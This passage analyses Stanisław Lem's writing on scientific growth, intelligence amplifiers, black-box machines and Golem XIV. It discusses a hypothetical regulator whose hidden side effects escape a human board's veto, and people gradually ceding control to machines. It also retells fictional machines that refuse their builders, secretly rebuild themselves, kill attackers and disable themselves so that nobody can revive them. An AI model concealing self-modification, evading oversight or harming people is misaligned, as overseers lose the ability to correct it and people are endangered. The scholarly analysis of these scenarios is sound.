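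This supports Lem's claim, but "defer" understates what happens in the meantime. A civilisation that made fourteen thousand years' worth of discoveries in fourteen years would have been through something very like a singularity, even if progress slowed afterwards.

The calculation also counts against his first way to win. In this model, an amplifier that makes each scientist a thousand times as productive has the same effect as a thousand times as many scientists. It can do better only if it produces ideas that no number of ordinary scientists could have, or if amplifiers keep improving without end. Lem believed the first was possible. He was careful about the second, and in a note to a later chapter he allowed that some law of nature may limit the construction of amplifiers (page 383).

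Lem makes the same objection to unlimited numbers in a long note (pages 375 to 378) answering the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson had suggested that an advanced civilisation would take its planets apart and enclose its sun in a shell with about a billion times the Earth's surface. Lem replied that the shell would only postpone the need to control births, with a terrible loss of landscape and freedom. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, so at the population growth of the 1960s, a doubling every 35 years, the shell would fill up in just over a thousand years.

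### The record since 1964

The million journals never appeared. In 2018 the publishers' association STM counted about 42,500 active peer-reviewed journals, roughly 33,100 of them in English. STM's definition of a journal is narrower than Price's, but no plausible definition would account for a more than twentyfold difference.

The number of papers has followed Price's law more closely. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found average growth of 4.1 percent a year over the history of modern science, a doubling every 17.3 years. STM also put recent growth at about 4 percent, with more than three million articles a year. The literature had therefore not levelled off by 2018, midway through the period in which Lem expected growth to slow.

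Growth in the number of researchers has slowed. According to UNESCO, the number rose by 13.7 percent between 2014 and 2018, a rate at which it doubles in about 22 years instead of ten. Only one person in 860 does research, so a shortage of people can hardly be the reason. Money, which Price listed among the possible limits, is a more likely one.

Lem's point about the falling yield of research has held up best. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years.

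The economists measured percentage growth and Lem counted discoveries, so this figure is not directly comparable with his fifteen years, though the two look very close. In Lem's figures, total discoveries grow at a steady 2.3 percent a year while the number of scientists doubles every ten years. By the economists' measure, the yield per scientist would therefore halve every ten years, which is a steeper decline than they found but in the same range.

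Some critics think the fall in research productivity has been exaggerated. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, percentage growth falls even when ideas are no harder to find. Even on his account, research increased 23-fold for the same yearly gain, so its yield still fell by a factor of 23, or by half about every 16 years.

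The writer Alexey Guzey objected to the four economists' measure for the whole economy, total factor productivity, which is the part of growth left over after counting labour and capital. It also reflects regulation, the business cycle and errors in the data, so it measures ideas poorly. This objection doesn't apply to the result for computer chips. One possible reply to that result is that any single line of research gets harder as it ages, while new lines open elsewhere, as transistors did when vacuum tubes were reaching their limits. Lem's picture of science as a tree that keeps growing new branches allows for this, if someone is free to work on the new branch.

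Evidence on specialisation points more towards his "defeat". The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) found that American inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, working in narrower fields and forming larger teams. He attributed this to the growing amount a newcomer has to learn. Lem says little about teams, although ten specialists working together can cover a field that none of them could master alone. But they have to spend time explaining things to each other, and the number of pairs grows from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred. The time a larger team spends in meetings can easily cancel out the benefit of its extra knowledge.

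## Lem on building a machine cleverer than its builder, 1964

To get past the information barrier, Lem's civilisation needs machines that think better than the scientists who build them. He credits the idea of an "intelligence amplifier" to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. Ashby (1956) had argued in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* that people of ordinary ability could start building one straight away.

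### Ashby's choice among all possible answers

Ashby thought society had become too complicated for its members to understand, and that it was no use waiting for another Napoleon or Archimedes. Few people had scored above 150 on IQ tests, and nobody above 200. The Romans could have bred stronger slaves, he wrote, but the great gain in physical power came from Watt's steam engine. A workman of the 1950s could use a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one horsepower. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give an average person an IQ of a million.

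For Ashby, solving a problem means selecting the answer from a set of possibilities, and producing the possibilities is easy. His example is a 13-symbol equation from school trigonometry. If each symbol can be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73, so a code of 73 yes-or-no signals can express any of them. Colliding air molecules also produce a series of such signals, because each molecule turns either left or right. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the code for the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce the codes for false equations just as often, so the true one still has to be selected.

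Ashby then answered the obvious objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers could have objected similarly that no lever or pulley gives out more work than a person puts in. Yet one stoker can drive a whole factory, because he uses a little energy to bring coal into the furnace and the coal supplies the rest. Selection can also happen in two stages. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a yes-or-no decision, which is one bit of selection. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others makes a selection of 15.6 bits.

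His machine consists of two connected parts. One contains the problem, and the other makes random changes to it until a condition set by the designer is met. The machine can therefore settle only in a state that meets the condition, although the designer never worked out which state that would be. Ashby had built a small device of this kind, the homeostat, with four boxes of electrical parts that disturbed one another. Whenever its needles left the centre, it switched between settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until it found one that kept them there.

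The homeostat shows that a machine can find something its designer didn't know. But the designer still has to specify what counts as a solution, which is harder for a society than for the homeostat's needles. In one example, Ashby specifies an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. These conditions could allow a bad solution, since a government might meet all three by deporting the poor.

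Blind search is also slow. At a million strings a second, a machine would need about 390 million years to try every string of 13 symbols. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more bits in the same time. Ashby knew this. He claimed only that his method might work, and spent the second half of his paper on ways to shorten the search. If each symbol can be tested on its own, 13 × 50 = 650 trials are enough. It also helps if a small change in a setting makes only a small change in the result, because the machine can then keep moving in whichever direction improves the result. Ashby thought this was common in nature but not in chess, where moving a rook by one square can lose the game.

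Lem doubted that Ashby's amplifier could replace a scientist (page 145). The amplifier can choose between paths, but a scientist sometimes has to guess that a path exists, as physicists did when they introduced quanta. Ashby had an answer, because the random strings include equations nobody has thought of. But somebody has to supply the symbols and the test, and a new theory may require changing both.

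### An IQ of 10,000

Lem's amplifier is more modest than Ashby's. He gives it an IQ of 10,000 and says it is no less feasible than a machine a hundred times as powerful as a human (page 94).

This multiplication has the same flaw as the fivefold rise in *Brain Wave*, since an IQ score is a rank within a population. Horsepower has a true zero, so it can be meaningfully multiplied by a hundred, but psychologists set the average IQ at 100 only by convention. On the usual scale, with 15 points to a standard deviation, multiplying an average person's score by a hundred gives 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the average. The same multiplication would raise that person by only 330 standard deviations if the average were set at 50, and by none if it were set at zero.

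Older tests divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. An IQ of 10,000 would then give a ten-year-old a mental age of 1,000, which means nothing either, because scores on such tests stop rising around the end of adolescence. Ashby's bits do have a true zero, but by that measure looking up a telephone number ranks far above deciding whom to call. The figure of 10,000 therefore expresses little more than a hope that machines will exceed human thought as far as cranes exceed human muscle, but Lem's argument doesn't depend on the number.

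### The jumper and the ciliates

Anyone who tries to build a machine cleverer than themselves seems to face a paradox. Lem says that if they write the machine's program, that program already limits its intelligence. He compares the task to lifting oneself by one's own hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet.

The paradox is weaker than it sounds, even for machines that people program completely. A program can apply its author's rules faster and more accurately than the author can. Lem mentions chess programs that play at the level of an average player, and admits that he can't play that well (page 138). According to the introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's paper, a program had just beaten the world backgammon champion, though backgammon uses dice and one match doesn't prove much. The problem is more serious for tasks that nobody knows how to put into rules.

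Lem's solution is that the builder can treat the amplifier as a black box and judge it only by its answers, without designing the mind that produces them. Lem imagines two people in front of a ditch. One won't jump until he has measured gravity and the strength of his muscles and understood how his cerebellum controls his legs. The other jumps, and if he lands on the far side, he has solved the problem. His brain has done very complicated mathematics, but he couldn't write it down, because the parts of the brain that handle symbols aren't the ones that control a jump. Lem wanted an amplifier that could likewise solve problems without having to put its method into words.

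His other example shows that people can also build with parts they don't understand. Ciliates are single-celled organisms that swim by beating tiny hairs. If they swallow powdered iron with their food, a magnetic field outside the aquarium affects how they move. The field is then the input and their movement is the output, and nobody needs to know how a ciliate works inside. Lem says that researchers had done this, but admits that the result had no known use and was very far from an amplifier.

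People already depend on machines they don't understand, but somebody understands each of them, so society as a whole has the knowledge. Lem points out that even society as a whole would not understand a black box (pages 96–97). He thinks this is less strange than it seems, since everyone uses a brain without knowing how it works.

The brain proves that a black box can be as clever as a human being, but not that one can be a hundred times cleverer. The jumper's skill also took a long time to develop, first through evolution and then through trial and error in childhood. Lem himself objects that a technical evolution relying on trial and error might take hundreds of thousands of years or more, and he says he doesn't know how to start one (page 99). He suggests trying everything, including living cells and solid materials.

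### Judging a machine by its answers

In his discussion of machine consciousness, Lem describes a machine whose results are hard to judge (pages 130–131). A gigantic gramophone contains a hundred trillion recorded answers and plays the right one whenever somebody asks a question. It can even laugh at a joke. The questioner can expose it by waiting a while and then asking it to retell the joke in its own words. For the gramophone to pass this test, its designer would have to record whole conversations instead of single answers. If a speaker has a thousand possible remarks at each turn, five turns make a thousand trillion conversations, ten times as many as the gramophone has recordings. A good test of a black box therefore uses questions that its builder could not have prepared for.

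An answer may also be too complicated for anyone to check by reading it. If a machine produced a theory of society as equations, Lem expects they would be too long for anyone to keep in mind (page 146). The machine could simplify them, as a physicist does for a lay audience, but every simplification leaves something out, and the result might still be too hard. Lem recalls a fairy tale in which a sage brings a king a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally a few large books carried by a slave, which are still too much for the king.

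People can test a theory they can't read by comparing its predictions with what happens. This works well for next year's harvest, but people would have to wait a century to check for a side effect that takes that long to appear.

### Farming information

Lem did not think the best way to automate science was to build an "electronic superman" (page 247). He admired the brain but thought that evolution had shaped it to control a body. A skier on a slalom course regulates far more variables than a mathematician at a desk, mostly without thinking, whereas conscious thought handles only a few variables at once. Lem adds that scientists can't overcome this limit by working together, because in the end one person has to understand the whole solution (page 249).

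Computers have trouble with many variables too. According to Lem, a large machine that performs a million operations a second can go through all the values of five variables in two hours, but six variables would take thirty thousand such machines several dozen years (page 238). These figures are inconsistent. Two hours at that speed is 7.2 billion operations, which allows each of the five variables about 94 values. Adding a sixth variable with 94 values would increase the time for one machine to about eight days. Lem is right about the general problem, though, since seven variables would take two years and eight would take nearly two centuries.

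A fertilised egg deals with vastly more variables and does it without equations. Lem puts the information in a mature organism at about 10^25 bits. He says that writing down every chemical reaction in its development would take quadrillions of formulae, more than would fit on all the land and oceans of the Earth. (He must mean Polish quadrillions, which are 10^24. An English quadrillion is 10^15, which would leave half a square metre for each formula.) But someone who only wants the organism can fertilise the egg and wait, without writing down any of the reactions.

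Lem proposed to grow scientific theories in a similar way, which he called "information farming". Molecules would carry pieces of information, combine with one another and mutate, and a theory would develop from them as an organism develops from an egg (page 251). His model was the human genotype, since sperm hold far more information in a given volume than the brain does. Lem also wrote that any machine for making theories has to collect facts, generalise from them and check the generalisation against new facts (page 242). The machine releases only theories that pass this "quality control".

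The difficulty is in making a molecule's survival depend on whether its theory is true. A cold river kills organisms that are badly adapted to it, but inflation does not destroy a molecule that encodes a false theory of inflation. Somebody has to translate economic data into chemical conditions under which the molecules with truer theories do better, and this may be as hard as finding the theory. Lem called the whole idea highly hypothetical (page 86).

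### How far trained systems fit the description

The essay *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* argues that Lem saw that machines built on fixed rules would be inferior to fuzzier ones that had evolved. There is a good case for this, because developers of a modern neural network don't write the rules it follows. They usually start with random connections, let software adjust millions or billions of them to reduce the errors on a set of examples, and then test the network on held-back examples. This last step is Lem's quality control. Even the developers can't fully explain how the finished network reaches a particular answer.

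Other parts of his description fit trained networks less well. Lem says that a very complex black box has no algorithm, because it may react differently to the same situation (page 98). A trained network is an algorithm, though an extremely long one. Anyone with a copy can read every number in it and, with the same settings, repeat its calculations, but people lack a short explanation of what the numbers do.

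Training is also less like a blind jump than Lem's metaphor suggests. For every connection, the software calculates whether making it stronger or weaker would reduce the error. This works because a small change in a connection usually makes a small change in the error, which is the kind of continuity Ashby hoped for.

Lem wanted his farm to take information directly from nature, without it first passing through any brain. Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, so they don't meet this condition. A program that learns from laboratory measurements to predict the shapes of proteins comes much closer, although people chose the measurements.

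Lem knew of the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. He describes it on page 142 as a device with random connections that can learn to recognise simple shapes such as digits and letters. He thought its successors might help to explain intuition, but the practical use he had in mind was machines that could read, which would save operators the work of translating every problem into machine language.

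### The regulator and the two drugs

Lem dismissed the revolt of thinking machines as a new version of an old satanic myth (page 92). He allowed that machines above a certain level of complexity might develop something like a personality, but he thought it would be nothing like a human one, so there was no reason to expect human ambition or malice. He still didn't think that machines without bad motives were harmless.

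He illustrates this with a plan by Stafford Beer, a British management theorist whom he takes for an American. Beer wanted to run a steel mill as a homeostat, a system that reacts to every disturbance by restoring its own balance, as a living organism does. Lem asks whether such a mill would be allowed to destroy its competitors, since one that worked too well might bankrupt them and damage the whole economy (page 102). Beer left major decisions to a board of owners, but the mill's "brain" would still make moral decisions whenever it cut wages or dismissed workers to improve efficiency.

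An obvious remedy is to put a larger black box in charge of the smaller ones and have it enforce labour law and fair competition. Lem gives this regulator the task of keeping the standard of living high, and then works out what might happen (pages 103–107):

1. The regulator forecasts that population growth will lower the standard of living, perhaps within a year and perhaps in thirty.
2. It finds a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and proposes to add it to the drinking water. Its program requires it to announce its plans, so a board of human advisers hears of this one and stops it.
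3. It tries less direct measures, such as encouraging late marriage and rewarding small families. Suppose they don't work well enough.
4. Meanwhile, one drug prevents tooth decay and another prevents baldness. Each causes a genetic mutation that has no effect on fertility by itself, but people who inherit both mutations have fewer children.
5. The regulator detects a statistical link between the tooth drug and slower population growth. It reports this to the board.
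6. The board's scientists test the tooth drug on animals and find no effect on fertility, because animals don't take anything for baldness.
7. The regulator promotes the tooth drug. Both mutations spread, more people inherit the two together, and the birth rate falls.

The regulator has given the board all the information it has. It has no data about genes and no concept of its effects on people. It only searches for correlations that help keep its variables within limits.

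To see how the animal test goes wrong, suppose for simplicity that the drugs act directly instead of through genes, and that half of all husbands take the hair drug. The table shows yearly births per thousand couples.

| | Husband without hair drug | Husband with hair drug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife without tooth drug | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wife with tooth drug | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The regulator and the scientists are both correct. The regulator works with the averages and detects a fall of 10 percent, while the scientists' animals all belong in the first column, where the tooth drug makes no difference.

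Lem's genetic version is less plausible. He makes both mutations recessive, so a person is affected only after inheriting two copies of each. If each mutation makes up 10 percent of the copies of its gene, this happens to one person in 10,000, and the regulator would hardly find a correlation in the birth statistics. At 50 percent it happens to one in 16, but the mutations would take generations to become that common. Lem admits the example is crude, and he cites thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, as evidence that something similar could happen.

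### Why a board with a brake is not enough

The scientists could have avoided this mistake. If they had given the tooth drug to a random selection of women, many of the women's husbands would have been taking the hair drug, and births would have fallen. But such a trial finds only effects that appear while it is running and that somebody has thought to measure. Testing the drugs in combination wouldn't help the board much, because a thousand medicines make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

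Lem also doubts the board because in most cases it won't know whether to use the brake. If it uses the brake too often, the regulator no longer regulates anything and society falls into chaos. Lem also finds it unclear whose interests the board would represent, and he thinks an American one would have blocked free health care. By the time the harm is obvious, a hundred years may have passed and every sixth child may have a short tail. Or the population may have become less intelligent, because intelligent people are harder to regulate.

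Each veto also pushes the regulator towards more roundabout methods. The board and the regulator resemble Ashby's two connected parts, neither of which can come to rest until the other does. They will settle on the first policy that keeps the standard of living up and that the board sees nothing wrong with. That policy may be harmless, or its harm may be hidden. More frequent vetoes remove policies with visible harm, but they don't help the board tell harmless policies from those with hidden harm.

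Later in the chapter, Lem considers giving the human controllers machines of their own (pages 147–149). He imagines computers that coordinate the economy of each continent, with people above them who settle disputes. The problems are too complex for these people, so they need other computers to check the first ones. But two machines may weigh the same conflicting interests differently and make different recommendations. The person in charge has no independent way to tell which is right, and can only toss a coin. Lem thinks a law against machines too complex for people to assess wouldn't last, because the economy would come to need them.

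The coin toss is less absurd than he makes it sound. If two good machines disagree only because the options are almost equally good, a random choice does little harm. If they disagree because one has made a serious mistake, people at least know that something is wrong and can look for the cause. It is worse if both machines make the same mistake, because they then agree and people have no such warning.

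Lem recommends using black boxes for experiments and limited tasks, and leaving decisions about society to people (pages 109–111). He seems to have doubted that this could last. At the end of the chapter, he describes a society in which people still have the final say and machines only give advice. Whenever people ignore the advice, things turn out worse, and after several painful lessons humanity becomes an obedient child (page 153). Nobody has seized power, and the machines don't want it. This is a more convincing account of how people might lose control than the revolt he rejected, because every step is reasonable for the people who take it.

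### Whether the *Summa* contains a singularity

In *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, Giulio Prisco finds in the book a concept close to Vinge's singularity, a point past which people can no longer imagine what will happen. His main evidence is Lem's remark that machines will bring surprises and dangers that nobody can yet imagine. A post with almost the same title on Lem's official site is an excerpt with the same wording as Prisco's review, so it isn't a second opinion.

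The passage only partly supports Prisco. He quotes Lem as saying that machines will have personalities utterly unlike human ones, but Lem wrote that nobody knew whether they would have personalities at all. Lem then said he would try to outline a few of the future problems anyway, including the regulator, which he wouldn't have attempted if he had believed in a strict prediction horizon.

Lee Billings, in Nautilus, compares the book with Ray Kurzweil's singularity and concludes that civilisation can avoid decay only if humans become obsolete in some way. That conclusion fits the obedient child at the end of the chapter better than Lem's stated aims. Lem wrote that nobody intended to replace people in civilisation as a whole, and that the new technology would give them more control over their own bodies (page 91). Majewski (2018) puts this at the centre of the book, which he reads as a project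 for humans to direct their own evolution. Even Prisco says that Lem was not a singularity enthusiast.

It remains unclear whether Lem described a self-improvement loop. The best evidence that he did is a sentence on page 86 about building "ever greater" amplifiers, which would at first be the scientists' allies and then "quickly leave scientists behind". Lem doesn't say that each amplifier would help to build the next, though this could happen if some of the scientists they helped were building amplifiers. He attributes the plan to "many cyberneticists" and doesn't say who would build the later machines. "Quickly" refers to how soon the amplifiers would overtake people, and they could do so without improving any further.

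In Lem's main discussion of amplifiers and black boxes (pages 93–99), no amplifier designs another one. He mentions black boxes that might become "creators of Technology", but only to say that he doesn't want to fantasise about them (page 99). The coordinating computers on page 152 extend their control to more of society "in the course of their own evolution", but Lem does not say that they make themselves more intelligent.

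His solution to the paradox also makes a self-improvement loop harder to start. A builder who grows a black box without understanding it has no blueprint to improve. If the box works like the jumper, it has no more access to its own method than the jumper does, and its skill at a task wouldn't help it design a better box. It could still improve on itself by growing many new boxes and keeping the best. But it would have to test each one, and if a test means watching an economy for ten years, being cleverer wouldn't shorten the wait.

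The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, whom Joanna Zylinska cites in her introduction to the translation, says Lem believed that reason will develop without limit and at some point surpass human intelligence. But Jarzębski also says Lem rejected the assumption that more reason automatically brings a greater ability to design. A self-improvement loop needs that assumption, because without it a machine could be far more intelligent than its builders and still be unable to design a better machine.

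## Lem's Golem XIV, a machine that raises its own intelligence, 1973 to 1981

In the *Summa*, Lem left it unclear whether a machine cleverer than its builders would improve itself. In *Golem XIV*, such a machine does improve itself, and it tells an audience how. Lem published the first half of the book in 1973, in a collection of introductions to works that don't exist. The lecture in which the machine describes its own growth followed in the separate Polish edition of August 1981, according to Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII*. Both halves appeared in English in 1984, in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, translated by Marc Heine.

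Lem presents the book as a scholarly edition. The invented title page in the Polish text of Lem's *Golem XIV* (2019) gives the publisher as Indiana University Press and the year as 2047. Irving Creve of MIT writes an admiring foreword, and a defender of the Pentagon writes a hostile introduction. Two lectures by the computer follow, then an afterword by Creve's colleague Richard Popp. Creve explains that most of what Golem says is unfit for publication because nobody alive would understand it.

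### A strategist that loses interest in war

In Creve's history, the United States wants a computer that can plan strategy better than any general. Engineers build every generation of computers themselves until about 2000. Then they begin to breed them as programs inside the federal computer network, at night when it is least busy, and get 65 generations in barely a decade. By Creve's figures, the 14 or so earlier generations took nearly four years each, while a new one takes eight weeks. That is about 25 times as fast, much less than the thousandfold acceleration he claims for the idea.

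The builders want machines that think freely and still obey. They build loyalty to the President and the Constitution into the machines' structure, like a biological drive, rather than teaching them ethics. A Professor Patch warns that a clever enough machine may question any such principle, or find a way around those it can't openly oppose. Officials ridicule him, and later prototypes pass their tests. In 2023 Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells the military that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world. The government has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines compute with light), and it lends the last two to MIT.

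Golem had also rebuilt itself without telling anyone. Speaking to a congressional committee, it compares its silence to that of Daedalus, who didn't tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax.

The Pentagon's defender says the builders knew they couldn't assemble a mind greater than their own, so they made an embryo that would develop by itself. He compares it to uranium, which needs a critical mass to start a chain reaction, and says a machine below a certain "informational mass" never begins to perfect itself. Turing had used the same comparison for ideas in 1950. The comparison suggests that growth runs away once it has started, but Golem's 1981 lecture describes it differently.

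### The zones of silence

Golem assigns the human brain the value zero and imagines inflating it like a balloon. Its IQ rises to 200, 300, 400, until the balloon enters a layer of cloud, a "zone of silence". There the brain stops functioning, because it is too large to work in its old way and can't yet work in a new one. If it gets through the cloud, it comes out much stronger and rises towards the next layer.

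Natural selection can't take a species through such a zone, because paralysed animals don't survive. Golem got through by dividing itself in two below the barrier, so that one part could restructure the other. It also kept a rescue program meant to revive it after a failure. It has since realised that the program could not have worked, because some of the changes are irreversible, and it admits to having had "more luck than sense".

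A mind can't tell beforehand whether it is entering a tunnel or a trap. Golem argues that each mind can describe itself only with the means of its own level, but planning the next level takes richer means, which it will have only after it arrives. Golem compares this to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate has on him. It says that a general theory of safe crossings can be proved impossible, but doesn't give the proof.

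Every zone has more than one route through it, and some routes produce a kind of mind that can never cross the next zone. Golem compares these minds to insects, which have more species than all other animals together but cannot evolve beyond their external skeletons. The factory had rejected Golem XIII for a "schizophrenic defect", but according to Golem XIV, the earlier machine had gone deep into the first zone by another route and got stuck.

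In Golem XIV, a brain's energy needs rise exponentially from one zone of intelligence to the next. A brain of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one of the eighteenth would turn the continents into lava. Both claims roughly fit a tenfold rise per zone. If a human brain uses 20 watts, a brain of the twelfth zone would need 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity uses today. One of the eighteenth would need a million times more, which would heat the Earth's surface to about 640°C, close to the temperature of the coolest lavas.

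Larger minds therefore have to leave, first for a ring around the Sun. Eventually they become as dense as neutron stars and think at the edge of a black hole. Golem suspects that older minds elsewhere are doing this instead of sending signals. In 1964 Lem had preferred a different explanation for the absence of signals, that old civilisations isolate themselves. Golem thinks the known laws of physics limit how intelligent a mind can become, though it doesn't rule out that a mind could change those laws.

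### Why the levels stop understanding one another

Golem can talk to people only by leaving out what matters most to it. It compares this to giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible only if the leviathan shrinks until it looks like a flea. It also compares people to chimpanzees that have learned sign language, which can understand a human being as a keeper, a runner or a father, but not as a priest or a mathematician.

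The difficulty is mostly one-sided. A higher mind can contain the lower one's whole picture of the world and speak to it in those terms. Golem can model its visitors well enough to predict what they will say a good while later. They can't do the same to Golem, but Popp, who knew it for years, thought it "not altogether unpredictable", at least in how it treated people. The prediction horizon in the book is therefore only partial.

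Golem says people can go on learning without limit, "but only in a human way". They don't notice where their understanding ends, just as a traveller can circle the globe forever without meeting an edge.

### Honest Annie and the last night

The military builds Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator") after Golem XIV. After nine months of education, Annie cuts itself off from the outside world, and the authorities suspect sabotage. Golem explains that Annie has crossed one more zone than Golem has, so people hear nothing from it, and Golem itself learns little from Annie's few remarks. Annie runs without outside electricity because it can release nuclear energy by thinking in the right way. Golem outlines the principle, that a properly directed thought can act on the matter that carries it, and doesn't mind revealing it because nobody present could use it.

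A group called the Humanity Salvation Squad tries to blow up both machines. First the brakes of its truck jam, then a radio transmitter fails. Later two members fall ill with meningitis, others suffer burns, and an explosion kills four. Each accident happens further from MIT than the last. Popp believes that Annie was responsible, and compares the machine to a man who chases flies away from his papers and swats them when they keep coming back, without wondering what they want. Lem had dismissed the revolt of the machines as a myth in 1964, and the deaths here are not part of a revolt either.

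A few hours after Golem's last lecture, at 2:10 in the morning, Golem and Annie briefly draw more power and then stop drawing any. Golem never speaks again. Specialists find internal damage, and most think the machines caused it deliberately so that nobody could revive them. Popp doesn't know whether they moved on to a higher level or perished in the attempt.

To less intelligent observers, a machine that breaks down and one that ascends to higher intelligence look alike. The builders thought Annie's silence and Golem XIII's behaviour were breakdowns, but Golem XIV reinterpreted both as stages of an ascent. This resemblance makes Golem's theory very hard to test, because a believer can count every broken machine as evidence for it.

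### What Golem argues and what it only asserts

Golem admits it doesn't know why the obstacles to growth cluster in layers instead of spreading out evenly. It mentions that atoms and stars also come in separate lumps, but says this explains nothing. Golem is therefore asserting that the layers exist, although it offers some arguments that seem to support the claim.

One comes from Gödel's proof. Golem compares the truths that a mathematical system can't reach to islands that no series of steps connects to the mainland. But a mathematician can add one of these truths as a new axiom and get a stronger system that is one line longer. Repeating this produces an endless series of very small steps, which is the opposite of what Golem needs.

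Gödel's work better supports the claim that every crossing is a gamble. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, or that of a stronger system that contains it. If a mind reasoned like such a system and insisted on proof that its successor would reason consistently, it could never accept a successor at least as strong as itself.

Golem also treats human genius as a sign that people live just below a barrier, comparing it to the surface tension that appears where water meets air. But it has already explained genius as a rare combination of ordinary genes, like being dealt a full suit at cards. Any large population with varied genes would produce geniuses, whether or not there was a barrier above it.

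The gamble also depends on a mind being impossible to copy. If each crossing works half the time, a mind that risks itself will survive ten crossings once in 1,024 attempts. If it can send ten independent copies into each zone and continue from one that succeeds, it will get through all ten zones 99 percent of the time. It can also keep a copy from before each crossing, in case the route later proves a dead end. Golem's partly irreversible quantum processes may rule out copying, but an ordinary digital program can be saved and restarted. The mind would still have to recognise which copies had succeeded. It could start by testing them on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

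Growth in steps is still possible. Suppose each part of a mind adds 10 units of ability, while coordinating each pair of parts uses up 2. A new design reduces the loss per pair to half a unit, but also uses up a fixed 45 units.

| Number of parts | Ability, old design | Ability, new design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 24 | 21 |
| 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 32.5 |
| 20 | none | 60 |

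A mind that grows one part at a time reaches 30, then has to fall to 24 before it can rise above 30, even if it changes design at the best moment. The new design reaches its own peak at about 20 parts, and the mind must then fall again before it can rise further.

For minds to grow like this, the drawbacks of size must eventually outweigh the benefits, and the better design must be an improvement only above a certain size. There must also be no useful mixture of the two designs, because a mind that can replace its parts one by one and gain a little each time grows smoothly. Lem's version requires a much deeper dip than the one in the table, since ability in a zone of silence falls to almost nothing. A mind with enough spare material can avoid the dip by building the ten-part version separately while the old one keeps working, which is close to what Golem did when it divided itself.

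### A singularity, a satire or a theory of evolution

Owczarek (2019) argues for the first reading in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* ("Reason Liberated: Golem XIV as an Example of the Technological Singularity"), published in a University of Łódź journal. She focuses mainly on the singularity as the arrival of a conscious machine that escapes human control, and Golem fits that description well. She also places it, with some reservation, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's category of "quality superintelligence", a mind at least as fast as a human one and much more intelligent. But she doubts Golem's claim that reason can free itself from the body, because some human mental powers work only through a body. In the English abstract, she adds that Lem was far from imagining computers as omnipotent.

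The book doesn't contain a singularity in the sense of a break in history, though. Golem has no interest in applied science and leaves people no inventions. The world soon forgets it after it falls silent, and when Popp returns many years later, he finds the visitors' gallery above the dead machine empty. In the lecture about itself, Golem uses "singularity" only for the place where physics breaks down, as in a black hole.

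Owczarek counts *Golem XIV* among Lem's serious treatments of the future, unlike grotesque ones such as a story in *The Star Diaries*. The frame is still funny. Newspapers decide that "Golem" stands for "Government's Lamentable Expenditure of Money", and a general tries to assault a computer that recommends universal disarmament. The machines refuse to fight, and the only reason a witness gives is that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. The joke about the arms race depends on their refusing, so the refusal is poor evidence that Lem expected real machines to do the same.

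*Votum separatum*, on Lem's official site, presents the book as the culmination of his philosophy and credits him with the idea of the selfish gene a few years before Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. In the 1973 lecture, Golem argues that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, and that it makes no difference to the code how well they are made. It regards evolution as a decline, from microbes that live on sunlight to complicated animals that need a brain to make up for their defects. Biologists such as William Hamilton and George Williams had already explained evolution from the gene's point of view in the 1960s, so Lem was early but not the first. If Golem is right, evolution was never heading towards intelligence and won't help a mind that wants to become more intelligent.

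Lem accepted part of this, but his comments don't commit him to the zones of silence. He says in *Lem's opinion* that many of Golem's views about the accidental creation of man are his own, though Golem expresses them with more emphasis and pathos. He rejects Golem's belief that human emotions and the morality of the Gospels are superfluous. While writing the lecture, he also concluded that a brain could exist without a personality, which is why Golem says that imitating a particular character would restrict its mind.

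### Lem's later essays

In the late 1980s Lem gave up fiction and wrote only theoretical and philosophical essays on the same subjects as his stories, as *Kybernétés’ Skeptical Shadow* recounts. In "Thirty Years Later" (1991) he lamented that the *Summa* had gone almost unnoticed, according to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*. The essay is mainly about his forecast of virtual reality, which he defended against the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, an early critic of the book.

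Machine intelligence comes up more directly in *The Mystery of the Chinese Room* (1996). Lem took the title from a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules isn't the same as understanding. Lem had raised a similar doubt with his gigantic gramophone in 1964, sixteen years before Searle.

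Doubts of this kind are consistent with Lem's earlier view. In the 1981 lecture, Golem already describes early computers as corpses that solve problems faster than the living, without understanding them, yet counts them among its ancestors. Lem could therefore deny that the computers of the 1990s understood anything and still believe that a later machine would.

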